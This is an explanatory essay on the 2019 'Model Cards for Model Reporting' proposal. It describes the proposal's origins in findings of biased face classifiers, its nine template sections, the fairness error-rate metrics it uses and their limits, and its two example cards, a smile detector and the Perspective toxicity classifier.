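# "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019): the original proposal and its design

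## The problem the paper set out to solve

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained machine learning model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Margaret Mitchell was the first author, and her eight co-authors were Parker Barnes, Timnit Gebru, Ben Hutchinson, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elena Spitzer, Lucy Vasserman, Simone Wu and Andrew Zaldivar. The team posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in October 2018, with Google email addresses for eight of the nine authors. They revised it in January 2019 and presented it at the end of that month at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*) in Atlanta.

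"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should also publish a one- to two-page record of what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it performed. The performance figures should cover separate groups of people and conditions of use, singly and in combination, as well as the overall average.

### Models, scores and thresholds

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect these examples, called training data, often with the right answer attached to each one. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers well. Other people can use the trained model without knowing anything about the examples behind it. To find out how well the model works, developers run it on evaluation data kept out of training and count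 the errors. If the evaluation data includes few people from some group, the count gives little information about the model's errors on that group.

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as labeling a person in a photograph as a woman or a comment as toxic. Many classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and then use a decision threshold to turn the score into an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a comment that scores 0.7 counts as toxic and one that scores 0.4 does not. With a threshold of 0.8, neither counts as toxic. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so whoever sets it has to balance the two kinds of error. The same threshold can also produce quite different error rates in different groups.

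### Releases without documentation

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that no standard procedure existed in 2018 for documenting the performance of trained models, although organizations were using them in health care, hiring, education and law enforcement. The documentation that developers did supply contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls. Researchers had found systematic biases in commercial systems for face detection, criminal justice and the filtering of toxic comments. According to the paper, these errors came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected had reported them.

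The paper's main example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Gebru, who later co-wrote the model cards paper, then tested three related products in *Gender Shades* (2018). These commercial services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, classified the gender of a face in a photograph.

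Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects in two existing collections of test faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru first assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the range of skin color between them. Three annotators labeled each face by perceived gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. These labels follow the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the three services on these faces in April and May 2017 and found the following error rates.

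| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate here is the share of a group's faces that the service assigned the wrong gender. (Buolamwini and Gebru define it as one minus the positive predictive value, a different quantity, but their figures are consistent only with the definition used here.) The three products were about 88% to 94% accurate overall, and vendors could have advertised those figures. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

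Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the picture quality was good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's service made no errors there except on darker-skinned women, of whom it misclassified 23.8%. Because the portraits had steady lighting and showed people facing the camera, the researchers expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. The study measured gender classification, not the recognition of individuals, in products as they stood in 2017.

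A buyer could not have learned any of this from the vendors. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, none of the three companies reported performance on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Only IBM returned a confidence score with each answer. All three set the decision threshold themselves and did not let customers change it, so customers also had to accept the vendor's trade-off between the two kinds of error.

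Mitchell and colleagues overstate the case somewhat when they write that biases emerged only after deployment, and that prospective users have "no way of understanding the systematic impacts" of a model beforehand. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2015 report in which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology found that nine gender classification algorithms were 1.8% to 12.5% less accurate on women's faces than on men's. They also cite 2012 work showing that face recognition systems of the kind American police use were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Some of the evidence was therefore public, but it did not come with the products. A customer who wanted figures for a particular product and a particular group had to build a test collection and hire a dermatologist, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

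### Why one breakdown at a time is not enough

The Face++ results also show why "Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for evaluating models on combinations of groups. The service had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% on darker-skinned men and 34.5% on darker-skinned women. The rate for darker-skinned men was its lowest for any combination of skin type and gender.

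Mitchell and colleagues call an analysis of such combined groups intersectional, a term they take from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), Crenshaw argued that American courts treated race and sex discrimination separately. The courts measured sex discrimination by the experience of white women and race discrimination by that of Black men, so a harm particular to Black women could count as neither. The first case she discussed was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*.

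In Mitchell and colleagues' brief retelling of that case, Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors over its hiring practices, and the judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women "had no chance of being employed" there.

The logic is sound, but several of the facts are wrong. The dispute was chiefly about layoffs, and General Motors had employed DeGraffenreid. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company hired her on June 12, 1973 and laid her off on January 15, 1974, during a recession. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first. Before 1970, the St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. Other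 women made seats and upholstery there in those years, but none of them was Black. The layoffs covered everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production. DeGraffenreid and four others argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the plant's past exclusion of Black women.

A single judge, Harris Wangelin, decided *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc.* (1976) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, although the retelling refers to "judges". As Crenshaw reports, he held that the women could sue over race or over sex "but not a combination of both". He found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The appeals court did not fully accept his reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims because the Supreme Court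 had since protected neutral seniority systems, even those that prolong the effects of earlier discrimination.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" cites Crenshaw's 1989 account of the case, which does not mention secretaries. They appear in her later retellings for a general audience. Her 2015 Washington Post essay, *Why intersectionality can't wait*, contrasted white secretaries with Black men on the factory floor, and in her 2016 talk, *The urgency of intersectionality*, she said that DeGraffenreid applied for a job and "was not hired". The model cards paper seems to have followed the popular version rather than the scholarly one it cites.

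This does little damage to the argument about models. An employer can hire white women and Black men and still shut out Black women, and separate breakdowns by sex and by race will not reveal it. In the real case, though, the plant did employ some Black women. In late 1973 it had 155 among roughly 8,500 workers, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. A headcount by race and sex together would have shown them as badly underrepresented but employed. Weeks later, almost all of them lost their jobs under a rule that mentioned neither race nor sex. The headcount would not have exposed that harm, because breaking a figure down by group exposes only the harms that the figure measures.

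Combined groups are also smaller, which makes statistics about them less reliable. Crenshaw also described this problem, using *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a suit over promotions. The court did not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics on Black women, a sample too small to support her claim. *Gender Shades* has the same problem in places. Its South African subset contains about 27 lighter-skinned women, and Face++ and IBM each made no mistakes on them. With so few faces, the true error rate could still be around one in ten.

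Sorting people into groups requires labels, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote that it is not always clear how a dataset should record race or gender, or whether it should. Depending on the context, they recommended labels that people have chosen for themselves or labels clearly marked as someone's perception. If neither was possible, they suggested using datasets of public figures whose identities are publicly known.

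### Precedents in other industries

Mitchell and colleagues pointed to older industries that had already faced the same problem. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues took this comparison from an earlier paper on documenting datasets, of which Gebru was the lead author. They observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting results.

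Two further precedents concern results that differed by sex. Crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics arrived only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had developed through trials on men alone led to overdosing in women. Among its sources for this, the paper cites a 2013 notice from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which required lower recommended doses for certain sleeping pills containing zolpidem. The paper adds that in 1998 the FDA made it mandatory to break down trial results by age, race and gender, but it cites a 1989 FDA guidance on drugs for the elderly, which cannot document a rule made nine years later.

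The revised version of the paper adds a comparison with the TRIPOD statement, a 2015 checklist of what medical researchers should report when they publish a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. TRIPOD is arguably the closest of the four precedents, since it also covers predictive models reported on by the people who built them. The FDA precedent is much less similar, because drug companies report results by sex to meet a regulator's requirement, whereas model cards, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed them, are voluntary.

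### Documents for data and documents for models

Several groups of researchers were proposing documentation for machine learning at about the same time, and most of them started with the data. Datasheets for Datasets, led by Gebru, adapted the electronics datasheet to datasets of any kind. Data Statements, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, covered language datasets, with attention to whose speech or writing they contain. The Dataset Nutrition Label borrowed its format from food packaging. Mitchell and colleagues described model cards as a complement to this documentation of the data that goes into a model. A model card describes the trained model, including its type, intended uses and measured performance.

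"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists FactSheets, a proposal from IBM, among documents about datasets, but they don't quite belong there. A FactSheet is a supplier's declaration about a complete AI service, which may contain several models, so it describes something larger than a model rather than an input to one.

*Gender Shades* contains both kinds of information that "Model Cards for Model Reporting" aims to separate, facts about data and measurements of a model's performance. It reports that 86.2% of the people in one face dataset had lighter skin, which belongs in a datasheet. A reader of that datasheet might suspect problems for darker-skinned women, but the 34.7% error rate of IBM's service for this group could only be found by testing the finished product on their faces.

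## The nine sections of a model card

A model card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues suggest what to include in each, but they say the list is not exhaustive. Developers can adapt it to the model and its readers, and no prompt is compulsory. The table gives the prompts as of the January 2019 revision.

| Section | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer; date; version; type of model; training algorithms, parameters, fairness constraints and features; paper or other resource; citation; license; contact |
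| Intended Use | Primary uses; primary users; out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Relevant factors; evaluation factors |
| Metrics | Performance measures; decision thresholds; approaches to uncertainty and variability |
| Evaluation Data | Datasets; reasons for choosing them; preprocessing |
| Training Data | The same details if possible; otherwise at least the distribution of groups |
| Quantitative Analyses | Unitary results (one factor at a time, such as women); intersectional results (two or more factors together, such as older women) |
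| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data; effects on human life; mitigations; risks and harms; especially fraught uses |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Further testing needed; groups missing from the evaluation data; advice on use; the ideal evaluation dataset |

### Model Details and Intended Use

The Model Details section gives basic identifying information. Readers can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest, the date to work out which techniques and data were available at the time, and the version number to match a known bug to the right release. The model type is mainly useful to engineers, who can use it to infer the assumptions behind the design.

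Mitchell and colleagues added the license field after their October 2018 version, which had none. The field is still in use. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a tool that drafts cards from a model's files, and License is one of the fields it fills in. The tool left considerably more sections empty when it had no research paper to draw on.

The section does not require companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, so they can leave out a good deal. The 2018 version of the paper said that corporations and academic groups might differ in how much they are "able to disclose". The revision says "choose to disclose", which acknowledges more openly that the organizations make the decision.

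In the Intended Use section, developers name the tasks and users the model is for. A buyer can use this to judge how well the model is likely to handle unusual inputs. Developers may define the use as broadly as they like, even as "labeling images". Such a broad definition rules out little, so the list of out-of-scope uses is the most useful part of the section.

Mitchell and colleagues based the entry on out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys, and on similar disclaimers in electronics datasheets. The developer lists technologies that people could easily confuse with the model and related situations in which they might try to use it, and recommends a better alternative if possible. One of the paper's examples warns against using a text model on passages shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another restricts an image model to black-and-white pictures and refers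 users to the same group's color classifier. Users can check their input against either warning before running the model. However, the developer has to foresee a misuse to warn against it, and users can ignore the warning.

### Factors, and the labels they require

A model may perform differently on different groups of people, with different instruments, such as cameras, and in different environments, such as poor light or humid air. Mitchell and colleagues call these groups, instruments and environments "factors" and ask the developer for two lists. The first list contains the relevant factors, across which performance could foreseeably vary, and the developer explains how it identified them. The second contains the evaluation factors, for which the card reports results. If the lists differ, the developer explains why.

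The card for a face detector might list skin type as a relevant factor but give no results for it, because no suitable test set had skin-type labels. Someone who saw only results by age and gender could easily assume that nothing else mattered. With separate lists of relevant and tested factors, a customer can see that skin type went untested and test it before relying on the product. A developer can still avoid admitting this by leaving skin type off both lists, and only a reader who knows the field would notice.

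Results by group also depend on whether the race and gender labels in the test data come from people themselves or from someone else's perception of them. The 2018 version did not say when to use which, and the revision added that it depends on the context. This is sensible because the two kinds of label have different uses. A face classifier works only from appearance, so perceived gender may explain its errors better, while self-identified gender shows whether it misgendered the person. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they may responsibly infer. The dataset's documentation should report who labeled the data, what instructions and pay they received, and how often they agreed.

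Few datasets in 2019 were suitable for this kind of testing. In 2025, Sony AI released a much better one for images of people, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that it tests fairness across data subjects, instruments and environments, the same three kinds of factor as in the model card. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, it contains 10,318 images of nearly 2,000 people, taken with their consent across 81 jurisdictions. Springer Nature Communities' *FHIBE* explains that participants reported their own demographic details, which reduces the risk of mislabeling. Nature Asia reports that the dataset's creators found the work challenging and expensive. But Sony AI's *data card* lists older people and lighter skin colors as under-represented, and only adults could take part.

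### Metrics: four ways to count errors

Every result from a yes-or-no classifier is a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN). Four error rates follow from the counts of each type.

| Rate | Formula | For a smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling faces that it marks as smiling |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling faces that it misses |
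| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of its "smiling" answers that are wrong |
| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of its "not smiling" answers that are wrong |

FPR and FNR are shares of the people who truly belong to a category, while FDR and FOR are shares of the model's answers. The paper's own smile-detector card misdescribes FDR and FOR in both versions. The 2018 wording amounts to the overall error rate, and the 2019 wording comes closer to describing FPR and FNR.

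Some of these rates correspond to formal definitions of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered decisions such as loans, and argued that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group. Equality of opportunity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

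Each side is a true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − FNR. Two groups therefore have equality of opportunity exactly when their FNRs are equal. Equality of odds, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, also requires the probability of a positive prediction to be equal across groups for people whose true outcome is negative (Y = 0). That probability is the FPR, so equality of odds means equal FNRs and equal FPRs.

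Mitchell and colleagues state both equivalences but omit a qualification that matters in practice. Equal FNRs amount to equal opportunity only if the positive outcome is the desirable one, like repaying a loan. In a tool that predicts crime, a positive prediction means that someone will reoffend. The people who stand to lose an opportunity are those who would not reoffend, so the rate that matters to them is the FPR. Equal error rates also don't guarantee accuracy. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds. A card therefore has to show the rates themselves as well as the gaps between groups.

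In an invented example, a smile detector runs on 1,000 photos of people in Group A, 500 of them smiling, and 1,000 photos of people in Group B, 200 of them smiling. Its false positive rate and false negative rate are both 10% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, marked smiling (TP) | 450 | 180 |
| Smiling, marked not smiling (FN) | 50 | 20 |
| Not smiling, marked smiling (FP) | 50 | 80 |
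| Not smiling, marked not smiling (TN) | 450 | 720 |
| FDR | 50/500 = 10% | 80/260 = 31% |
| FOR | 50/500 = 10% | 20/740 = 3% |

The detector satisfies equality of odds, but an app that used it to collect smiling photos would pick wrongly about three times as often for Group B. This is because Group B has a lower base rate, meaning that a smaller share of its faces are actually smiling. The detector therefore has more unsmiling faces to misclassify and fewer smiling faces to identify correctly.

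Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the general rule. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives and (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also FDR / (1 − FDR). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same FDR and FNR, their FPRs must differ unless the classifier makes no false positives. Only a perfect classifier can make all four rates equal across the two groups.

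Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when reoffending rates differ this much, equally reliable ratings must have unequal error rates.

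A developer therefore has to decide which error matters most. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four rates and explaining which ones took priority during development. In their example, the operators of a surveillance system may care most about missed detections, and the people under surveillance about false alarms. The paper cites Chouldechova but does not mention the conflict between the rates. The revision adds that equal results across groups correspond to how fairness "is often defined". A reader could conclude that a good card shows equal results on every measure, which is arithmetically impossible for any imperfect model when base rates differ.

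The developer also reports the decision threshold and the reason for it. Ideally, a digital card would have a slider that shows readers the error rates at other thresholds. For models that produce scores, the paper suggests comparing how the scores are distributed in each group, or using pinned AUC, the measure in its toxicity example. Letting developers choose the measures suits the variety of models, but it also lets them pick the ones on which their model looks best, and the only check is the request to explain the choice.

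### Evaluation data and training data

The developer uses the Evaluation Data section to name the test sets, explain why it chose them and describe any processing, such as dropping images without faces. Mitchell and colleagues want some of the test sets to be public so that outsiders can repeat the tests. In 2018 they wanted each dataset to come with a datasheet or a similar standard document, but in the revision they accept any documents that show where the data came from and what it contains.

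"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also proposes testing models beyond typical use. Suppose a developer trains a model on people of similar appearance and background, and an employer plans to use it in a workplace where the staff are like them. A test set that matches the staff shows how the model performs in ordinary use. The paper suggests adding another made up of people who may be harder for the model, such as children, the elderly and people from outside the usual workforce. Otherwise, the model's weaknesses would only become apparent when it was used on visitors and new employees. Reporting results separately for the harder test set also prevents a large number of easy cases from hiding the failures. If no real data exists for some group, developers can generate artificial examples. The weakness of the idea is that the developer picks the hard cases, and the paper says only that such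 a test "may be valuable".

Ideally, the card would describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data, but the paper allows less detail when the training data is proprietary or subject to a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, the developer should at least give the distribution of groups and anything else that hints at likely biases. This concession probably made the proposal easier for companies to accept, and test results reveal more about a model's behavior than a description of its training data would. But without that description, an outsider cannot explain a failure or check whether the test examples were also in the training data, which would inflate the results.

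### Quantitative Analyses: small groups and fair comparisons

The quantitative analyses section reports the model's results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how closely language models match the answers of human populations, also calls for combined results. It adds that a model can match a national average simply because its errors for different groups cancel out.

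Error rates for small combined groups are especially uncertain. Suppose that Group B in the invented example includes 20 smiling women over 60, and the detector misses two of them. The FNR is again 10%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 3% to 30%. For the 500 smiling people in Group A, it runs from about 8% to 13%. A chart without intervals would make the two results look equally reliable. Mitchell and colleagues ask for intervals only "when possible", so developers can omit them even for small groups, where readers need them most.

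Even very large datasets can have too few people in some subgroups to compare models reliably. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients, using a test set of 50,650 people. Of the groups defined by one factor, 75% had enough patients for a reliable comparison, compared with 31.3% of groups defined by two factors and none defined by three. In simulations of groups with ten patients, the 95% intervals were slightly too narrow and contained the true value 91.4% of the time.

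Developers have several ways to handle results for small groups. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, attaches a confidence interval to every result and lets users set a minimum group size, though a minimum excludes the smallest groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses patterns across all groups to estimate performance for those with fewer than 25 observations. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) applies a similar idea to systems built on language models. It averages a group's own result with the result expected from the other groups, giving the group's own result a weight of σ² / (σ² + d), where d is the uncertainty of that result and σ² is how much groups really vary around the expected value. The estimate for a group with little data therefore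 moves toward the expected value. This improved accuracy in the paper's tests, but it could also understate a real failure in a small, unusual group, the kind of failure a model card should expose.

No such method corrects for a badly chosen sample. Kawano and colleagues took conversations that users had rated and deliberately picked rejected responses about twice as often as others. The estimates were wrong even with more ratings, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A card therefore needs to explain how the developer selected the test examples. The template has a prompt for why the developer chose a dataset, but none for how they sampled examples from it.

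Comparing a model's performance across groups can mislead even when the data is good. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups themselves differ, for example in health. Equal or unequal performance is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is fair or flawed.

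They recommend an additional comparison that adjusts for a known difference between groups. In the invented example, reweighting Group A's photos so that only 20% show a smile would raise its FDR to 31%, the same as Group B's, so the base rate explains the whole gap. With real census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial and ethnic gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrollment in public health insurance. The adjustment cannot always distinguish gaps that come from the data from gaps that come from a poorly fitted model. It also requires assumptions about why groups differ, which are hard to justify in a one- to two-page card.

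### Ethical Considerations and Caveats

In the 2018 version, Ethical Considerations was a place for extra steps such as review by an external board. The revision broadened its purpose to showing readers which ethical problems came up during development and what the developer did about them. The prompts cover sensitive data, uses that affect health or safety, measures to reduce risk, and who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Policymakers and people affected by the model have the most to gain from these answers. But a developer that cannot determine the risks may note that it considered them and that they remain unknown. Such a note is honest if the developer really looked into the risks, but readers cannot check whether it did.

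Caveats and Recommendations covers concerns that the other sections don't, such as groups missing from the test data and what an ideal test set would contain. These details help whoever tests the model next. The section overlaps with the explanation of why relevant and evaluation factors differ, so a developer who didn't mention a missing group there can do so here.

### What the template misses for generative models

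Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their framework could document any trained model, but their metrics suit models whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Generative models produce open-ended text or images, and their behavior varies with the wording of the prompt. In *Position* (2026), Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth argue that model cards omit the testing details that determine whether a generative model looks fair.

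They demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They used four kinds of request to have it write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted how many of its 3,200 responses contained any of 12 words they associated with stereotypes. The table shows the rate for whichever of the four groups fared worst.

| Request | Highest stereotype-word rate in any group |
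|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Explain a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a hiring memo | 4% |

An auditor who flagged any group above 5% would flag all four on the story request and none on the memo. The groups looked similar when averaged over all requests.

The contrast between stories and memos is large, but part of it may come from the word list, which includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional". Stories are likely to use such words more often than memos, whoever they are about. The memo's pass is also uncertain because each group had 200 memos, so a rate of 4% means eight responses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

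Vladimirova and colleagues propose a supplement called a Fairness Card, with eight mandatory fields. The fields for identification, intended use, the groups tested, metrics and mitigations resemble parts of a model card. Others cover which harms are in scope and how the developer will monitor the model after release. The largest addition is the evaluation protocol, in which the developer reports the requests and their paraphrases, the settings that control randomness, the number of responses per request and how refusals were treated. Developers must also identify the software or people that scored the responses, and describe how the product differs from the underlying model, since a company may add hidden instructions and safety filters. The Fairness Card also requires results for combinations of groups, which the 2019 paper only recommends.

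A conscientious developer could report much of this under Metrics and Evaluation Data in the original template, but the template includes no reminder to do so. In this audit, Qwen refused at most 0.125% of requests about any group, so the case for reporting refusals rests on other studies. Vladimirova and colleagues also concede that developers could game a Fairness Card by choosing requests that make their model look good.

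## The two example cards: a smile detector and a toxicity classifier

Mitchell and colleagues filled in their template for two models, a smile detector trained for research and a commercial model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each card fits on a page.

### The smile detector

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed the smile detector in 2018. It is a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to pick out visual patterns. The developers trained it to recognize faces, then adjusted it to detect smiles. The training and test photos came from CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities. Each picture has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Smiling", "Male" and "Young".

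According to the card, the model is intended particularly for younger audiences, and its uses are adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photos. It is not suitable for detecting emotions, because the labels record how a face looks, not how the person feels. This warning is useful because *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) mentions smile detection as a way to gauge customer satisfaction, which requires inferring feelings from faces.

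The card's charts show FPR, FNR, FDR and FOR by gender, by age and for the two combined, at a decision threshold of 0.5. The error rates range from 4% to 14%. The researchers calculated the 95% confidence intervals by bootstrap resampling. They repeatedly drew random samples from the test results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rates each time. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated rates.

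The model had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning it was wrong unusually often when it labeled them as smiling. It also had a higher false negative rate for men overall, so it missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues explain both results in the body of the paper, but the card's caveats mention neither. Someone with only the card would have to find these results in the charts, using the card's confusing definition of false discovery rate.

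### Testing the advice

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model may be most useful when detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an app that collects "fun moments". But both of the model's weaknesses would matter in such an app. The app keeps the photos that the model marks as smiling, so the share it keeps wrongly is the FDR, which is highest for older men. It leaves out the smiles that the model misses, and more of those are men's. The paper also warns against using the model on a diverse audience, which is sensible but would exclude most photo apps.

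They also suggested further training on pictures of older men. A later study gives some idea of whether this would work. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained another smile detector on CelebA. Four of the five authors had also co-written the model cards paper. The study reports accuracy, FPR and FNR, and the other figures in this table follow from those.

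| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share actually smiling (calculated) | 56% | 40% |
| FPR | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| FNR | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| FDR (calculated) | 12% | 17% |

The detector was less likely to mark an unsmiling man as smiling than an unsmiling woman, but its "smiling" answers were still wrong more often for men. This is mostly the base-rate effect, since fewer of the men were smiling, and extra training pictures would not remove it. Older and younger people, by contrast, smiled about equally often, yet the FPR was 17.7% for older people and 13.4% for younger ones. More training pictures of older faces could plausibly reduce that difference. In the CelebA subset that *Balancing the Scales* (2024) used, young faces outnumbered old ones by about three to one. Denton and colleagues did not report results for older men, so their study cannot show how much of the card's gap more training would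 close.

### Doubtful labels and an untested factor

The error rates also depend on CelebA's labels. The card refers readers to the dataset's original paper for details of the labeling. But Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found that the only explanation there was that a professional labeling company had done it.

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. They disagreed about "Smiling" on 141 images, "Young" on 169 and "Male" on 23. The 14% disagreement about smiles is as large as the highest error rate on the card. CelebA's own smile labels are more consistent, conflicting in only 196 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. But *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimated that CelebA's labels are 85% accurate across all attributes. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes are therefore probably mistakes in the labels.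 The bootstrap intervals only show how much the results could vary with a different sample of photos, so they do not account for labeling mistakes.

The smile detector's card lists race and skin type as relevant factors but gives no results for either, on the grounds that no public smile dataset had the labels. The template calls for separate lists of relevant factors and evaluated factors, and the card uses them honestly to disclose this gap. But testing by race was possible, since *InclusiveFaceNet* (2017), which Mitchell co-wrote, had already reported smile-detection accuracy by race and gender on another dataset.

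For *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues, including Mitchell and Gebru, built a test set that covered skin type. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and found ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each. In October 2019 they ran commercial smile detectors on the pictures. Microsoft's and Amazon's products were both more accurate for darker-skinned people, by less than one percentage point. The differences by gender were larger, with accuracy lower for men by 4.5 points in Microsoft's product and 9 points in Amazon's. Microsoft's gap was almost entirely among lighter-skinned people, for whom accuracy was 8 points lower for men than for women. These results suggest that the missing skin-type test might not have revealed much, but they come from other products and only 80 people.

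The ethics entry is the weakest part of the card. Its two short sentences state only that the faces belong to public figures and that the researchers inferred no new information about them. That covers the celebrities in the dataset but not the people whose photos the model would process. Denton and colleagues wrote a much fuller ethics section for their similar model. They explained why they considered smile detection relatively harmless and criticized CelebA's "Attractive" and "Chubby" labels. They also declined to generate altered faces using the "Male" label, because that could reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way.

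### The toxicity classifier

The second card covers TOXICITY, a model in Perspective API. Google's Jigsaw unit launched the API in 2017 as a free service that scores comments from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment systems. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

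The intended uses listed on the card include helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about individuals. This is more cautious than Jigsaw's original pitch. Vanian (2019), in *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*, reported that Jigsaw had promoted the tool at its launch as a way for publishers to filter offensive comments automatically. Researchers later used the tool in ways that the card does not mention. In their review of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that used Perspective to filter the training data of language models and 61 that used it to evaluate such models.

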